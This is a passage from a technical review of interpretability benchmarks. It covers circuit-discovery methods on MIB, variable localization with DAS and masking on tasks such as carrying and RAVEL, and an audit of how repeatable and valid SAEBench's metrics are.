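Attribution patching and integrated gradients approximate exact patching, but exact patching does not always score better. It had the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but its CMD on Qwen was 0.49, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the Qwen result could be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples to save time. A more fundamental problem is that exact patching measures each edge alone, whereas the evaluation patches thousands of edges together.

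When a model has backup components, a component's measured effect can depend on how the patching is done. GPT-2 Small has "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that become active when the name movers stop working. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of both groups. With ordinary patching, the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, because the backups took over, while the backups had an effect of 0.74. When later components were held at their original values so that they could not compensate, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60.

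The JuntaLearner method accounts for interactions between heads by patching groups of them together. It starts with large groups and moves to smaller ones, learning which heads tend to belong to groups with large effects. Across 15 combinations of task and model, this worked better than training on single heads.

Overall, however, JuntaLearner improved only slightly on exact patching. With one setting per model, it scored 0.59 on faithfulness, the same as exact patching of single heads, and 0.65 on the damage done by removing the circuit, compared with 0.64 for exact patching. Holding later components fixed, which had restored the name movers' ranking, lowered scores on GPT-2 Small and Llama. JuntaLearner is faster on large models, taking about 15 minutes on Llama compared with 97 for exact patching. These experiments ranked at most 1,024 attention heads, and interactions may matter more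 when ranking individual edges.

UGS also considers many edges at once, but it didn't score highest in MIB. Interactions between edges probably explain some of exact patching's failures, but the comparisons so far don't show that they explain most.

### Testing against a known circuit

Faithfulness can't show whether a circuit is complete or whether it is the one the model actually uses. MIB's fifth model has a built-in IOI circuit, so both can be checked. Its design comes from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 models, 85 based on small programs and one on an IOI circuit. Training rewards each network when swapping a component's activation has the same effect as changing the matching step in the specified circuit.

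The score is AUROC, the same AUC measure used for probes but applied to edges. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, learned replacement values | 0.77 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 |
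| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.62 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

A random ranking should average 0.5, so the 0.44 (a mean of three attempts) gives some idea of the noise. Exact patching and attribution patching on nodes score well below that. Using too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, but exact patching's 0.28 means it tended to rank true edges below false ones. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72. The small sample alone doesn't explain this, so something systematic must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the method treats edges with negative effects.

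Methods also rank differently on InterpBench than on ordinary models. Information flow routes, which did badly on ordinary models, tie with integrated gradients over inputs, the best method overall. On GPT-2 Small, attribution patching did much better when it used counterfactual values to find the circuit (a CMD of 0.03) than when it used average activations (0.29). On InterpBench, average activations did slightly better. Mueller and colleagues had expected counterfactual values to do well on CMD and CPR because the evaluation patches in the same way, and the InterpBench result suggests that much of the advantage comes from this match. But InterpBench is a single small model with an artificial circuit, so its ranking shouldn't simply replace the others.

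### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in three ways. The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from attribution patching and the two versions of integrated gradients. The sequential ensemble uses integrated gradients to set the starting values for a slower mask-learning method. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

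Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the scores from integrated gradients and changed how they turn into a circuit. When they recomputed the scores on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 Small on IOI, and 6.5% in Qwen on the colour questions, were positive in some samples and negative in others. They dealt with this by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the training data. An edge stays in only if its confidence interval

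μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ

lies clearly on one side of zero, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores over τ samples. They also tried reserving a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges, and using an optimiser to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

The table compares the two teams' main entries with the baseline, integrated gradients over inputs, on the private test set. The baseline figures are from Mondorf and colleagues. Each cell again gives CMD, then CPR.

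| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The hybrid raised average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 but left average CMD at 0.03. Mondorf and colleagues had tuned their mask learning to minimise CMD minus CPR, which mostly favoured CPR because it varies over a much wider range. Improved edge selection shows no gain on these three combinations, and the colour questions have only 50 test items, so small differences there mean little. For IOI on Llama, however, improved edge selection reached a CPR of 2.39, compared with 2.04 for integrated gradients in MIB's own private results.

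Bootstrapping can improve one of the two measures while worsening the other. On the validation data for Qwen's IOI task, it raised CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but also raised CMD, where lower is better, from 0.025 to 0.285. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used it for CPR and the reserved share of positive edges for CMD. The optimiser found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the usual step-by-step search did, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the edge scores still don't closely reflect the edges' real importance.

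The third team's method, Isolating Path Effects, scores entire paths from input to output. On IOI it did well on GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, but badly on Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57 and a CPR of 0.35. Exact edge patching also did much worse on Qwen, so success on GPT-2 Small, the most-studied model, doesn't reliably predict success on others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric, but it doesn't compare running times.

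### New methods and new measures in 2026

Two 2026 papers improve the slope estimates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests RelP, which changes how slopes pass backwards through the model's non-linear parts. On Llama, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* instead corrects for the curvature of m. In one example, attribution patching had underestimated a head's effect by a factor of 4.4. On a task about comparing numbers, the correction raised agreement with exact patching on GPT-2's five most important heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. The correction also improved MIB scores, though not uniformly. The main exception was IOI on Gemma.

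*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) brought a larger improvement. Its method, MAttr, learns one score per component or edge. At each training step, it draws a random size k, mostly keeps the top k, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to strengthen the original answer. Training over all sizes produces one ranking from which researchers can cut a circuit of any size, whereas ordinary mask learning needs a new mask for each size. In September 2026, MAttr led MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

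An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves point out that faithfulness has no upper limit and that CPR gives too much weight to large circuits. They propose a measure called compactness. For each circuit size, it takes the share of examples in which the circuit still ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one, then averages these shares on a logarithmic scale of size. The range from 0.1% to 1% of the edges therefore counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. A wide margin between the two answers counts no more than a narrow one. On this measure, MAttr scored either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component.

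Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published node circuits with JuntaLearner's on MIB's public test set. The sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 combinations was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs were about 0.24 and 0.92. Random edge rankings have a CMD of about 0.73. Overshoot accounts for MAttr's high CMD and for most of its lead on CPR. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAttr, because its training maximises the preference for the right answer, and MIB lets entrants submit different circuits for the two measures. When the researchers capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, MAttr was ahead again.

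They also propose two tests that patch only the circuit. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears. "Net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks, because removing a part that every task needs would also destroy the behaviour. Across their own 15 combinations, MAttr nearly matched JuntaLearner on faithfulness (0.58 against 0.59) but scored lower on kill (0.55 against 0.65) and net (0.36 against 0.48). JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself and MAttr by patching everything else, so each does best on the test that resembles its training.

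*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes behaved worse on held-out examples, so researchers who run a method several times and keep the most faithful circuit may be discarding a better one.

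## Finding the variable a model computes with

A circuit shows which components a behaviour depends on, but not what quantities those components represent. MIB's causal variable localization track tests whether a method can find one of these quantities, such as the carried one in an addition. The track uses causal abstraction, in which a researcher writes a small algorithm as a hypothesis about how the model works. The researcher then changes one variable in the algorithm and the matching part of the model, and checks whether the two still give the same answer. Each method has to find the part of an activation that plays the role of the chosen variable.

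### Swapping the carried one

MIB's algorithm for two-digit addition is the one taught in schools. It adds the units digits, carries a one if the sum is ten or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. The carry is a variable that can be tested.

1. The original input is 17 + 25. The units come to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. The counterfactual input is 30 + 47. The units come to 7, so the carry is 0.
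3. In the algorithm, the evaluator sets the carry for 17 + 25 to 0 and leaves everything else alone. The units digit is still 2, but the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer becomes 32.
4. In the language model, the evaluator runs both sums and copies only the proposed carry features from the second run into the first.
5. If the model now answers 32, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair.

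This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap. Evaluators leave out any pair in which the model gets either sum wrong before the swap.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random, and the other half are designed to change the carry while keeping much else the same, such as 17 + 75 paired with 11 + 71. Removing the carry from 17 + 75 changes the answer from 92 to 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a method could pass by copying that answer without finding the carry. Mueller and colleagues think something like this happened in Llama. With the designed pairs, the carry seemed to appear in the middle layers at the last token, but with random pairs the same test failed completely.

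The design also determines what counts as a low score. A swap that changed nothing would be right on about half of the random pairs and none of the designed ones, so it would score about 25%. If all the designed pairs resemble the example above, copying the counterfactual's answer would score about 50%.

### Learning what to swap

Swapping a whole activation would replace far more than the carry. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a small set of directions and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

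h′ = h_b + P(h_c − h_b)

Here h_b and h_c are the activations on the original and counterfactual inputs, and P projects a vector onto the learned directions. Suppose activations have two entries and DAS has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8). If h_b is (5, 0) and h_c is (0, 10), their components along this direction are 3 and 8. The difference is 5, so the swap adds 5 times the direction to h_b, which gives (8, 4). The new activation has the counterfactual's component along the learned direction and keeps the original's component at right angles to it.

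DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them during training so that, after a swap, the model gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The researcher chooses how many directions to learn, and Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carry.

Differential binary masking (DBM) starts from a fixed set of features and learns which of them to swap. Each feature gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and its new value is

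f′ = (1 − m) f_b + m f_c

Training gradually pushes each m towards 0 (keep the original value) or 1 (take the counterfactual value). Mueller and colleagues applied DBM to neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and the latents of publicly available SAEs. As a control, they swapped the whole vector, which requires no training.

The benchmark tests every method at each layer, on a few hand-picked tokens. The leaderboard averages over layers, which lowers the score for a variable that the model holds in only a few of them. The score at the best layer is a better indication of whether the model holds the variable anywhere.

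### Position or letter

For multiple-choice questions, MIB's algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give an example that separates the two variables. The original question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the correct answer is C, the second option. The counterfactual question labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the correct answer is D, the fourth option. Swapping in the counterfactual position should make the model answer A, the fourth label in the original question, while swapping in the counterfactual letter should make it answer D.

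Swapping the whole vector at the last token of the last layer is bound to produce D, because the model is about to output it. This is why the control scores 100% for the letter variable on some models, which makes the position a more informative test. The table gives percentage accuracies for the position in the colour questions and for the carry. Each cell shows the average over layers, followed by the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

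| Method | Position, Gemma | Position, Llama | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| DBM on neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| DBM on principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| DBM on SAE latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

DAS finds the position much better than the other methods. SAE latents do worse than plain neurons and, at the best layer, worse than swapping the whole vector. The order is the same for Gemma on the easier science questions, where DAS averages 76, neurons 63 and SAE latents 54.

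*PLOT* (2026) also found that full DAS was the most accurate method on the colour questions. DBM scored 0.857 on principal components and 0.756 on SAE latents. DAS is slow, so *PLOT* first narrows down where to look and then runs DAS only there. This scored 0.875 in about 25 minutes, roughly 20 times faster than full DAS.

On the Nick-and-John sentences, the variables are the giver's name and position, and the features come from the four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that suppress the giver's name. The algorithm predicts a number, the receiver's lead over the giver in logits:

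lead = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

Each signal is 1 normally and −1 after a swap that reverses it. The predicted lead is therefore 2.82 without a swap and −1.19 after a position swap. The score is the mean squared error between the predicted and actual leads, so lower is better. DAS had errors of 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping the outputs of whole heads.

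Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the two variables can be separated, but the evidence for the name variable is weak. An error of 2.08 means predictions are typically off by about 1.4, while reversing the name signal changes the lead by only 1.54. Some of this error may come from the formula, which can't fit every sentence exactly.

### When a method can't find the carry

On Gemma, every method's carry score is close to what a swap that changes nothing would get, and Mueller and colleagues call these results chance level. Llama's results are a little better, probably because Llama, unlike Gemma, doesn't split numbers into digits. But DAS's average of 54 is only slightly above what copying the counterfactual's answer might achieve.

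These low scores don't show whether the methods failed or the models have no carry variable. The carry might lie along a curved surface in activation space, where methods that swap straight directions would miss it. Instead of computing a carry, the models could also have memorised many sums, or they could estimate the tens digit from the rough size of the two numbers.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem. Swapping a learned carry subspace did not support a simple causal account of carrying, but the paper warns that this negative result doesn't show that the network lacks carry information.

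A high score for the carry wouldn't be conclusive either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained swaps for two-digit addition with linear maps slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. Some of these swaps worked by linking two unrelated directions, one that distinguished inputs with the feature from inputs without it and another that changed the model's answer. These swaps had the right effect even though the model never used the first direction to control the second.

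Muratore and Mathis point out a related limit of interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only the answers and not the algorithm's internal steps. Two different algorithms get the same score if they predict the same answers after every swap.

### Moving Paris to Japan

A method that finds a variable may also disturb others stored nearby. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that both SAEBench and MIB have adapted, tests for this. It contains facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of its 3,552 cities, it gives the country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

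Suppose a method proposes a set of continent features. The evaluator runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and copies those features into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now continue with "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". RAVEL combines the two requirements:

cause = share of prompts about the target attribute whose answer changes to the new value

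isolation = share of prompts about other attributes whose answer stays the same

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

If a swap makes the model give the new continent for a city 80% of the time and leaves 70% of its other answers unchanged, the disentanglement score is the average, 0.75. A swap that changes every attribute and a swap that changes nothing both score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 does not indicate success.

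Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama2-7B, using the best layer for each. On entities that were not in the training data, SAE latents scored 48.6%, DBM on neurons 52.2% and DAS 56.5%. Ordinary DAS trains only for cause, so its training does not discourage changes to other attributes. A multi-task version that also trains for isolation scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new wordings of the prompts.

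Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and changing its latitude tended to change its longitude, whereas language and continent could be separated. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the model stores these attributes together. But all five look for sets of neurons or linear directions, so they could all miss attributes that the model separates in some other way.

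SAEBench's standard example uses one of the difficult pairs, where the SAE must change the country of Paris to Japan while keeping its language French. Karvonen and colleagues test cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. Huang and colleagues had chosen latents with a linear probe, but SAEBench trains a mask over the latents for both cause and isolation. It uses 7,000 examples for training, half for each goal, and a separate 3,000 for scoring. This gives the SAE more help, because the choice of latents depends directly on the effects of the swaps.

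A combination of multi-task DAS and masking reached a disentanglement score of 0.87 on the same test. This supervised ceiling shows how far the attributes can be separated in the model's activations, so if an SAE scores much lower, the activations can't explain the whole difference. However, the supervised method was trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

Unlike SCR, SAEBench's version of RAVEL leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, because including it often lowered disentanglement by about 0.02. The error may still contain information about Paris that works against the swap. MIB adds the error back, so an SAE's RAVEL scores in the two suites are not directly comparable.

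### New featurizers in the shared task

MIB's version of RAVEL covers the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the prompts ask about the attribute being swapped, so a swap that changes nothing again scores 50%. Some of the counterfactual inputs are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city without asking about any attribute. These are harder because the model has no answer ready for the swap to copy.

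In the variable track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition, one team entered two extensions of DAS. The orthogonal featurizer passes the features through tanh, which squeezes large values towards −1 or 1. The non-linear featurizer applies a small neural network before the tanh. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* compares both with MIB's baselines on Llama, again giving the average over layers and then the best layer.

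| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal featurizer | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Non-linear featurizer | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DBM on neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DBM on principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| DBM on SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

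Averaged over layers, both new methods beat DAS by 8 to 12 points. On the country variable, SAE latents averaged 50, no better than leaving the model unchanged. The gains were smaller on the colour questions, where the non-linear featurizer raised Llama's position score from 77 to 81. The orthogonal featurizer scored 53 on the carry in Llama, against 54 for DAS. The team did not submit a carry result for the non-linear featurizer.

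A flexible featurizer might itself compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that a featurizer with no limit on its flexibility can match any network to any algorithm. The competition's organisers therefore call for more controls to check that the new methods isolate concepts the model uses.

This is less of a worry here because the team used the extra neural network only during training, and the simpler orthogonal featurizer did about as well without it. The improvement may therefore come from better training rather than added flexibility. But this evidence doesn't replace a control, such as testing how well the same featurizer does on a variable the model is known not to use.

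### What each method sees in training

DAS learns features for a specific variable, whereas an SAE's dictionary is fixed before anyone chooses the variable. It would therefore be surprising if an SAE outperformed DAS, and Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods that learn features without labels.

The comparison between SAE latents and neurons (the entries of the activation vector) is fairer because the mask is trained on the algorithm's answers in both cases. An SAE offers many more features to choose from, but its latents generally did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues note that this agrees with the weak SAE steering results in AxBench.

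Lack of supervision doesn't seem to explain all of the SAEs' difficulty. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests MFA, a method that learns features without labels from the local geometry of activations. With the same kind of mask as the SAEs, MFA consistently beat the unsupervised baselines on the colour questions and RAVEL, and it often came close to the supervised methods. These results are on MIB's validation data, not its test sets.

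Supervised methods can also work with less information than DAS uses. Muratore and Mathis replace the full algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. They use the model's own probabilities as the training target. In the example with the labels X, C, P and A, suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. Dividing by the total of 0.85 gives about 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. A swap from this question into another should move the other question's probabilities to the same positions.

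This method needs no correct answers and can pair inputs at random. On MIB, it did about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. The researcher still has to specify the variable, which for some tasks means specifying most of the algorithm. For example, to test for a carry, the researcher has to list each sum with and without the carry, which requires solving the addition first.

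## Which tests separate better methods from worse ones

For a benchmark to give better methods higher scores, its test must be repeatable, discriminating and valid. The test is repeatable if running it again on the same object gives nearly the same score. It is discriminating if the differences between methods are larger than the noise. It is valid if scores rise with the quality the researcher cares about. Validity is the hardest to check, because a test can be repeatable and discriminating and still measure the wrong thing.

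In the May 2026 audit, Chanin checked six of SAEBench's tests: sparse probing, its larger version sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and helped create the synthetic data used for the audit's validity results. Chanin advises dropping SCR and TPP, but the evidence against TPP is stronger than the evidence against SCR at the settings researchers normally use.

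### Running the same test twice

Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench metric to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, makes a score reproducible but doesn't show how much the score would change with a different seed. Chanin therefore ran each test five times with different seeds on one Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and reads layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE never changed, so all the variation in scores, called reseed noise, came from the tests.

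| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
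| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a researcher should trust after testing each of them once. If one run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ. If σ were known exactly, 95% of chance differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 σ, or about 2.77σ. Five runs give only a rough estimate, s, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

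smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The smallest reliable difference between two SAEs on sae-probes with five latents is 0.008, so a gap of 0.005 is not reliable. For TPP at N = 50 it is 0.083, almost as large as the mean score of 0.094. An SAE would have to score above 0.177 or below 0.011 to differ reliably from one with the mean score. At N = 20, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues mainly report, the mean TPP score was 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. The smallest reliable difference is then 0.063, so even an SAE that scored zero would not be reliably worse than one with the mean score.

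Researchers can reduce this noise by testing each SAE several times and averaging the results. With S runs per SAE, the threshold becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t comes from a t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. Chanin reports thresholds of about 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s. Five runs per SAE would still lower the TPP threshold at N = 50 from 0.083 to about 0.03.

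The noise also depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the experiment on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1 8B, and concluded that standard deviations vary by up to a factor of about two. For SCR and TPP, the audit's results show much larger differences. TPP at N = 20 had a standard deviation of 0.016 on the first SAE and 0.001 on the GPT-2 one. For SCR at N = 500, the standard deviation ranged from 0.007 on Llama to 0.060 on GPT-2. Estimates from five runs are imprecise, but a researcher working on another model should measure the noise again instead of using these thresholds.

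RAVEL's disentanglement score is steady partly because the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, offset each other. Their standard deviations were 0.019 and 0.018, but their average varied by only 0.001. Presumably, a run that swapped more latents changed more of both the answers it was meant to change and the answers it was meant to leave alone.

Reseeding varies only what the seed controls. In automated interpretability, researchers also choose the language models, the instructions and the way of scoring explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested four kinds of methodological choice on two models and found that these choices account for most of the variation in scores. Its warning therefore still applies to anyone comparing scores from two papers, even though the table shows low reseed noise.

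### Telling SAEs apart

To see whether the tests can distinguish very different SAEs, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one of each type with 50 active latents and one with 100. Chanin trained each SAE on 1.5 billion tokens and tested it at intervals during training. The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of the four SAEs' average scores divided by the typical fluctuation of one SAE's score around its own trend. At a ratio of 1, the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations between checkpoints.

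| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| SCR, N = 50 to 500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

At small N, SCR distinguished these SAEs about as well as ordinary sparse probing did. But each SAE was trained only once, for about 12 hours on a high-end graphics card, so some of the differences may come from the training seed rather than the design.

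Most new SAE designs are small variations on old ones, which makes them harder to tell apart. Chanin tested this with four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. Each variant was trained three times with different seeds. Chanin divided the variation in each metric into shares due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. For SCR at N = 10, the variant accounted for 9%, the seed for 45% and the checkpoint for 46%. For sparse probing at k = 1, the shares were 5%, 71% and 24%.

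In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. In the real experiment, it exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 metrics. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement.

On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR at N = 10 and sparse probing at k = 1, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the 13 or so expected if the best variant were random on every metric. But if a researcher trained each variant once and compared them on one of these nine metrics, which variant scored best would depend heavily on the seed.

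The experiment shows that most SAEBench scores can't guide small design choices. Their failure to separate the variants is a fault only if one variant really is better, and nobody knows whether one is. The variants reconstruct activations differently but may be equally useful.

The training seed can also change what an SAE learns. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares dictionaries from different seeds with random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between the learned dictionaries stayed within 1.5% of the random baseline. Testing one trained SAE many times would not reveal this.

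### When the metrics disagree

Which SAE ranks best also depends on the metric. Chanin compared the rankings from each pair of metrics using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation was 0.44 among the four very different SAEs and 0.08 among the four Matryoshka variants, where one metric's ranking was almost no help in predicting another's.

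Some disagreement is to be expected, since a design may reconstruct well and separate concepts badly. It is more worrying when two settings of the same test disagree. Sparse probing at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4 on the Matryoshka variants. With only four SAEs, however, small changes matter a lot. The formula is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared rank differences) / 10

so swapping two neighbouring SAEs in one of two identical rankings lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The Matryoshka comparison also used only one training seed. The average over many pairs of metrics is better evidence of disagreement than any single pair.

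### Scores that fall during training

An SAE starts with random weights, so its scores on a good test should generally rise as it trains. Karvonen and colleagues used this as a sanity check in the 2024 paper that introduced SCR and TPP. They trained SAEs on 200 million tokens and tested them at the start and after 1%, 10%, 31% and 100% of training. They deleted up to 50 latents, filtered by the language-model judge.

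On average, SCR scores reached 85% of their final value in the first 10% of training. TPP scores for TopK SAEs had reached 80% of their final value by then, while those for the older ReLU SAEs took until 31% of training to do so. The second sanity check was whether scores have a single peak as sparsity varies. SCR scores for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a single peak, at an L0 between 20 and 100, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that TPP's relationship with L0 needed more study.

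Chanin's longer training runs gave a different result. As the SAEs trained, TPP rose for all four at N = 10 and below but fell for all four at N = 50 and above. SCR also fell at N = 500. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens at N = 10, and by 0.065 and 0.070 at N = 20, the SAEBench paper's main setting. TPP stayed nearly flat at N = 20.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Chanin calculated these slopes after leaving out the first 100 million tokens, which is half the length of the 2024 runs. Scores could rise quickly at first and then drift down. The 2024 experiments also used a different layer and a language-model judge. The slopes show that further training lowered some scores, but they can't confirm Chanin's suggestion that an untrained SAE would beat a trained one, because the analysis leaves out the untrained starting point.

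The SAEBench paper contains an earlier warning about TPP. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, and the SAEs for the random copy got higher TPP scores. They caution against comparing the two sets of scores, because probes on the random copy start from a much lower accuracy. But a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose, so the lower starting point doesn't obviously explain the higher scores.

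A test may be sound even if its scores fall as an SAE trains for longer. Sparsity training encourages feature absorption, so longer training might make some concepts harder to isolate. A researcher needs SAEs of known quality to tell whether the test is faulty or the SAE is getting worse.

### Building activations from known features

SynthSAEBench uses artificial activations made from known features, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build each activation as follows.

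1. They start with a fixed set of 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly, as in superposition.
2. For each activation, the software decides at random which features are present. A few features are common and most are rare, with base probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%. Some tend to occur together. On average, 34 are present at once.
3. The software then enforces a hierarchy. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, and a child can appear only with its parent. Siblings exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" would for a single animal.
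4. Each remaining feature gets a strength, and the activation is the sum of the strengths times the directions, plus a fixed offset.

The SAE sees only the sums. Because the true features are known, the evaluator can check how well the SAE recovered them. The first measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarities:

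MCC = mean over pairs of |w · d|

Here w is the latent's direction and d is the feature's, both of length one. An SAE with three latents whose similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would have an MCC of 0.7, the mean of the three. The second measure is F1, which treats each latent as a detector of its closest feature. An SAE can have a high MCC and a low F1 if its latents point in the right directions but are active too often.

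Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the standard SAE fewer latents than there are features, because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

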